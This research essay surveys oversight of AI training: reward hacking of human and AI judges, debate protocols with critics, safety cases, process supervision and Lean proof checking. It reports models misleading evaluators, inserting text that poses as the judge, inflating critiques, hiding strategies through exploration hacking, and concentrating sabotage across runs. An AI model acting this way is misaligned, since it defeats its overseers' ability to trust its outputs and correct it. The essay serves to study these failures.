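Suppose a model gives right answers to 30% of hard questions. In one answer out of 100, it makes a false claim and attributes it to a famous mathematician, and the judge always approves these answers. The judge approves 10% of the other wrong answers. It approves 80% of the right answers and rejects the rest because it can't follow them. In each round of training, the three kinds of answer become more or less common in proportion to how often the judge approves them.

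| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers with the false attribution | Other wrong answers | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 32% |
| 1 | 75% | 3% | 22% | 65% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | under 1% | 81% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | almost none | 85% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% | almost none | 95% |
| 30 | 4% | 96% | almost none | 99% |

For the first three rounds, training works very well because it removes the wrong answers the judge can recognise as wrong. After that, the model can gain more reward only by replacing right answers with the trick, because the trick always convinces the judge and right answers sometimes don't. Developers without an answer key see only the last column, which rises throughout.

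The false acceptance rate rises from 11% at the start to 94% after three rounds, when the model is most accurate. Few answers are wrong at that point, but those with the false attribution later become dominant because the judge approves them more reliably than right answers. If the judge approved every right answer, the share of answers using the trick would level off at about 3%.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the evaluation instead of doing the task well. Real training can go further than the example, because a model may discover tricks it never used before.

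### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when people are the judges. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model stands in for the human raters. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made on their own.

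People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question about a text and ten for each program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
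| Texts, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Texts, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the human reviewers wrote.

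These results look weaker now that Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have examined the code in their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the texts the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning of each text, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could only learn to sound right.

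They repeated the training for one of the table's three rows, the one with the general reward model. With a newer model and access to the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the texts hidden or cut short, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the part of the study with human judges, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

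The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. But oversight research can reasonably study cases where a model can't find the right answer and the evaluator training it can't check its answers.

### Training on an AI judge's approval

More recent experiments mostly use AI judges. In one experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, trained on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. In the first of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 65% to 81%, while the share of right answers went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Even if the judge passed every right answer, it must have accepted at least 54% of the wrong ones before training and 76% afterwards. Approval rose like this in three of the five runs.

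A judge that was not used in training and came from another model family also accepted more of the wrong answers after training (62%, up from 35%). Replacing the judge with a different model is therefore not a reliable way to detect reward hacking.

A third judge worked out its own answer without seeing the model's. It accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, and training the model against it didn't raise that figure. This is a good defence when the judge can solve the problem alone, but in that case an oversight protocol is hardly needed.

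### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether an opponent can protect a judge that is weaker than the model in training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the version of RLHF in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The study trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an unchanging judge. The judge alone solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training began slightly below this level and soon overtook it.

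In the version without a critic, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob first writes a short critique, which the judge reads along with the solution. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. If six of them favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and the model learns from both roles.

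The researchers used the right answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
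| Right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

When each run was measured at its peak, debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. The difference is only two percentage points, and it looks more certain than it is because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There was also only one comparison run.

The decline after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. With only the judge to go by, they would have kept training as accuracy fell.

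Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these tricks did not become common, though Alice still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The debate runs also learned more slowly, because they had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so it may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, neither side improved consistently after about 40% of the training. Alice seems to have stopped improving without turning to the tricks she used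 in the other runs.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward might mean that Alice is getting better or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let *RA* and *RR* be the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and *WA* and *WR* the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. Then

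MCC = (*RA* × *WR* − *WA* × *RR*) / √((*RA* + *WA*)(*RA* + *RR*)(*WR* + *WA*)(*WR* + *RR*))

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 665 of them and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.77. If it later accepts 693 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 72.5% to 93.3%, but its MCC falls to 0.35. Its accuracy is then 75%, only five points above the 70% it would get by accepting everything.

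The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can reveal reward hacking by either side. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one. A steady MCC shows only that training isn't making the judge worse, because a judge that always misses the same kind of error can also have a steady MCC.

### The critic hacks the judge too

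The debate runs succeeded only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. Bob's private reasoning had no limit. In preliminary runs without the word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to a post on the study by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

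The paper concludes that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. The restriction can also make real errors harder to point out, because a subtle mistake in a long solution may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with a word limit, Bob's critiques had problems. Some of his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge rejected them, and by the end of training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold capitals about catastrophic flaws.

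Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry little about Bob's honesty, though they do worry about his hacking. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue as hard as possible for his side, like a defence lawyer whose client may be guilty. This makes sense if the aim is to train Alice. But the user then gets an unchallenged answer from a model that was wrong on about a quarter of the problems even at its best. Most of those errors come from the limits of the model's ability, since training on the right answers still left it wrong on 22.7%.

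In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the right answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong answer and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge even faster. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a trend in the same direction within a family of models. A critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice helped the weakened judge more than a critique alone, and brought Alice's accuracy almost to the level it reached in debate with the normal judge. The debates were poor, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice replying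 in capitals.

### Three training studies, three results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their 2026 results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In the latter study, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

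Accuracy rose even though the judge got worse. This is possible because a judge that is nearly useless for deciding which answers to accept can still be tolerable for training. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones gives right answers four times as much reward, on average, as wrong ones.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training instead of training a model. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of the critic's first ones made no clear difference.

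| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Selecting among samples |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, answering in a single token |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | An easier mathematics collection | 28 problems in code, puzzles and formal proofs |
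| Limit on the critic | 50–150 visible words | 768 tokens per turn, including the private reasoning turn | No private reasoning |
| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Rejected more correct answers | A critic reduced hacking in code and proofs |

The word limits probably explain part of the contrast with Wells and colleagues, since the critic in the Google DeepMind study also took over when it could write at length. Kenton and colleagues emphasize task difficulty more. The model in the Wells study could already solve most of its problems, so it had less mathematics left to learn. The two studies differ in so many ways that neither explanation is certain.

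The disagreement with Gould and colleagues is about whether the critic needs training too. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Selecting the best of a few samples works on one problem at a time, so, unlike training, it can't produce a proposer that learns a trick on one problem and uses it on all the others. When the Google DeepMind researchers used only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a fixed critic may do well against selected samples and badly against a proposer trained against it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such general tricks and leaves open whether stronger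 pressure would make a trained critic useful.

All three studies used tasks whose answers a computer can check. In subjects where people don't agree on what counts as a right answer, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

### What can an imperfect protocol support?

A protocol that only keeps errors rare could still be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions.

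The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the whole data centre. They train the agent through debate, and their case for using it rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible | Training has levelled off, and the agent isn't passing up strategies that would earn more | Nobody knows how to rule out that it is holding back |
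| Good players of the game give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | A proof about the protocol, and tests of the human judgments it uses | Unstable arguments and systematic human errors |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Training continues on the work it does | Retraining comes after the mistake |
| An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Subtle sabotage may build up over many runs |

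The first claim is hard to establish because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might keep a strong counterargument hidden from people by never using it, and its reward would still level off as if it had mastered the game. The flat curves in the 2026 experiments therefore don't establish the first claim, though an argument for it would start from evidence of this kind.

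The third claim is needed because the agent may meet new kinds of tasks, or behave well only while it believes it is in training. In the sketch, the developers keep using debate to assess every answer and action after deployment, and regularly retrain the agent on the results. They check the finished paper more thoroughly, with several debates, and use it only if it passes them all, though repetition can't remove a blind spot the debates share.

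### Average errors and single disasters

Continued training limits the damage from mistakes that debate detects. Suppose one bad decision can cost at most $100 and the developers retrain the agent after every 50 decisions. Its mistakes can then cost at most $5,000 before the first correction. Let *D* be the largest possible loss from one decision, *k* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions and *ε′* the error rate that remains after training. The sketch gives a bound on the total loss that grows in proportion to

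*Dk*√*T* + *Dε′T*

If the agent makes 100 times as many decisions, the first term grows only tenfold, because the agent learns from its mistakes. The second grows a hundredfold, because it covers errors that training doesn't remove.

The fourth claim is about whether those remaining errors are tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run and 1% of its actions are bad, independently of one another. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of at least ten in one run is about 1 in 25,000. If a single bad action is enough, the chance is 87% with the same protocol and error rate.

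The small probability depends on the errors being independent. Over 100 such runs, an average error rate of 1% allows 200 bad actions, enough to fill one run with sabotage while the other 99 contain no errors. A system with harmful goals would have a strong incentive to concentrate its errors this way. UK AISI therefore assumes that each error is as harmful as possible, and relies on frequent retraining and resets to stop the agent from coordinating its bad actions. Developers would need to limit errors within each run, which is a stronger requirement than a low average.

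The sketch itself concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the wider approach because work on AI alignment has mostly used safety cases to justify a system after developers have built it. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training answers part of this objection, but the sketch still depends on someone correctly listing the dangers at the start.

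Two of the four claims fail when one mistake could be catastrophic, because retraining comes too late to correct it and a low error rate is no longer enough to keep the outcome acceptable. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and using debate to assess them before it carries any out, so that developers can reject some bad actions in advance. They say this would not fully repair the fourth claim, because a single bad action that the debate misses could still do irreversible harm.

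## Does checking the reasoning, or proving it by machine, close the gap?

In most experiments on oversight, the judge decides whether a final answer is right. A stricter judge could also check the reasoning and reject any answer that depends on a bad step. In mathematics, a computer can check every step.

### Marking the answer or marking the working

A teacher can mark an exam by looking only at the final answers or by reading the working. Training a model on marks for its final answers is called outcome supervision, and training it on marks for its working is called process supervision. Outcome supervision takes much less work, because one answer key is enough to mark any number of solutions.

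In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared models rewarded only for final answers with models given feedback on their steps. Both groups got about as many school word problems right, but getting the steps right as well required feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it. With the best method, 3.4% of the right answers had a mistake in the working, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier results.

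Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved on to harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written. A verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability *p* that a step is correct, and it scored a solution with *n* steps as

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Lightman and colleagues trained a second verifier only on whether final answers were right. For each of 500 test problems, each verifier chose among 1,860 solutions. The verifier that scored steps chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, and the second verifier did so 72.4% of the time. A majority vote was right 69.6% of the time. But the researchers counted every choice with the right final answer as a success, so these figures don't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

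Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers often automate it. They have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and they count the step as good if enough of the attempts reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper from a team at Alibaba, found that verifiers trained on these automatic labels were worse at finding errors than verifiers trained on labels from people or from an LLM that read the steps. This makes sense, because a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one. The team also found that many existing step verifiers partly judged the final answer instead of the steps.

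### Right answers from bad working

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. If Bob points out that crossing out digits this way is invalid, he has refuted the pupil's reasoning in both cases, but only the second answer is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested debates on mathematics. They told the judge to vote only on the final answer, and found that illogical working often led to a correct one. To check whether the models had memorized the answers from their training data, they collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, and the models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps. They concluded that the models were "laundering reasoning". They don't report how often this happened, and a model may also have guessed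 an answer from a few small cases and then made up a derivation.

Debate relies on false steps being evidence of wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions with right answers and 100 with wrong ones, and every wrong answer comes from a false step. If ten of the solutions with right answers also contain a false step, a judge who learns that a solution contains one can be 91% sure that its answer is wrong (100 out of 110). If 90 of them do, the judge can be only 53% sure (100 out of 190), barely more than the 50% before the critic correctly pointed out the false step.

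For this reason, Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments and used code and grid puzzles. They suggest marking mathematical solutions against a rubric that lists the points a good solution has to establish. A critic who refutes one of those points then refutes part of what the judge is marking.

An outcome-based test can also overstate how well a critic checks reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a problem about finding the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer asserted that the ratio is largest for a sequence that falls by the same amount at every step, and the rest of the solution depended on this claim. The critic repeated the claim without verifying it, went on to the arithmetic and endorsed the answer. Because the answer was right, an outcome-based test would count the endorsement as a success.

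The written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same year that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning.

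A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem even if the model guessed the result first and wrote the proof afterwards, so how the model reached its answer matters little. It matters a great deal for a policy recommendation, because the written reasons rarely prove the conclusion. A judge who finds them all reasonable may have checked a justification that had little to do with why the model recommended the policy.

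### Plausible working, wrong answer

If an argument starts from true assumptions and every step is valid, its conclusion is true. So when a judge approves every step and the answer is still wrong, the judge has missed an error, either in a step or in how the model read the question.

In another example from the same paper, the problem was to find how many sweets a teacher needs for 25 students. The proposer chose a worst case, added 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 24 and answered 300. The critic rated the derivation "logically sound" and marked the arithmetic as verified. The sum is 300, but the official answer is different. The critic had checked the calculation thoroughly without checking whether it was the right one for the problem.

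Such errors are much harder to see in research mathematics. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them.

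OpenAI also ran an internal model on the problems. After consulting experts, the company believed that at least six of its proofs were very likely correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. Models have improved a lot since then, but experts now have far more proofs to read as a result.

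### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind tried to save the experts some of this reading. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In December 2025, a research team gave the 700 problems still marked open there to Aletheia, an AI agent with a built-in verifier that checks solutions in ordinary language. Mathematicians then graded the solutions that passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results.

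| Stage | Number | Share of the graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that Aletheia tried | 700 | |
| Solutions that passed its verifier | 212 | |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Solutions that were technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Solutions that also answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the graded solutions were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had passed them. The verifier may still be a good one, because even a good verifier approves mostly wrong answers when very few of the submitted answers are right. We should expect few right answers here, since at least one mathematician had already searched for a published solution to each problem and failed to find one. The team couldn't evaluate the model's output on all 700 problems, so the verifier's false acceptance rate is unknown. The verifier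 did reduce the number of solutions to one that a small group could handle.

A perfect proof checker would have rejected 137 of the 200 solutions as flawed and kept the other 63. But 50 of those 63, nearly four in five, answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask (last row of the table).

Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but Aletheia didn't have those explanations, so it often used another legitimate meaning, which sometimes made the problem trivial. In other cases, the problem as stated on the site or by Erdős was missing a condition, which made it too easy.

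Problem 75 on the list shows how hard this can be to notice. Aletheia found a correct solution to a nontrivial problem, and the website's wording matched the 1995 paper where Erdős posed it. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős's own wording was flawed and that the intended problem was different. A reviewer who compared the solution with the website, and the website with the paper, would have found no discrepancy.

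Of the 13 remaining solutions, eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, down from nine at an earlier stage of the review, and the team's experts thought none of them was worth a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues report that the longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem.

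### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean can eliminate the flawed proofs, because a small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved in the code. An author who can't yet prove a step may write "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the code contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

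Machine-checked proof comes closer to soundness than any protocol with a human or AI judge. A persuasive argument has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof, and Lean checks a million-line proof as strictly as a ten-line one. The approach can also work on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems by searching for formal proofs.

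But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, the line of code that specifies what the proof must prove. Someone has to translate the original question into that line, and mistakes in the translation can look harmless.

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nothing below zero. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so in Lean 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a charity wants a proof that its budget rules never allow a deficit. A programmer writes income as *a* and spending as *b*, declares both as natural numbers and states the theorem as

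*a* − *b* ≥ 0, for all *a* and *b*

Lean accepts a one-line proof because no natural number is below zero. The theorem is true but irrelevant to the budget. A charity that takes in 2 million and spends 3 million has a deficit of 1 million, but Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0. If the programmer had declared *a* and *b* as integers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and nobody could prove the statement.

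The same rule can make the Lean version of a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, (*a* − *b*) + *b* is always *a*, but with Lean's natural numbers, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. A conjecture containing such an expression may therefore have a "counterexample" that doesn't refute the intended claim. Lean users know about this rule and usually write their statements to account for it. But rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for finding the statements where someone forgot.

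Lean mostly moves the gap from the proof to the statement rather than closing it. This is a big improvement when the statement is short and uses standard definitions, since a mathematician can read ten lines much more carefully than a thousand pages. The improvement is smaller when the statement depends on long chains of new definitions, each of which could contain a slip like the one in the charity's theorem. Lean doesn't help with a case like problem 75, where an accurate translation of Erdős's words would have given the wrong theorem.

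A translation can also fail to match the paper it comes with. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who wants to understand the solution is probably reading the one Lean hasn't checked.

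### 722 manuscripts

A formal proof also helps readers only if the paper has one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which its model tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

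The warning proved justified within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

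Only three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn after a day, but nobody had read them all by then, so the number mostly reflects how much checking had taken place. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no formal proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

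Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Besides increasing openness, this would help readers judge how far to trust an unchecked proof. They need to know how often the model produces a convincing argument that turns out to be wrong, and they can't learn that from its successes alone.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Lean would have caught the sign error, but readers would still have had to check that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper.

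### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers have long relied on software tests, which are a weaker machine check than proof. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. It checks only that input, whereas a Lean proof covers every case included in its statement. A program that passes 100 tests may fail on the next input, and the tests may misstate what the user wanted.

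*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives examples of faulty tests from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks whose tests AI models reviewed for the paper. One task is to remove special characters from file names, which leaves three files with the same name, "txt". The test requires the folder to contain three files called "txt", which no file system allows. A correct program gives the files different names and so fails the test. In another task, every program fails because the test never defines the data the program is supposed to read.

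Tests that are too easy are harder to notice because nothing visibly breaks. When the researchers rechecked the tasks that the first AI review had judged fair, they improved another 122, typically because a trivial program could pass the tests.

Broken tests can also mislead the judge in a debate. A critic can truthfully say that a correct program will fail its test, and the judge may take this as proof that the program is wrong.

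Better tests would fix these problems, but even good tests cover only part of what people want from a program. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the research organisation METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of the time, the agent's code passed the tests that human developers had written. METR's reviewers then read the code as a project's maintainers would, and found that none of the passing solutions they examined was ready to use without changes. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that others would find hard to maintain.

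Today's agents are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 38% is out of date. But the tests can still detect only the same problems. An agent trained on them gets the same reward whether a maintainer would accept its code or have to rewrite it.
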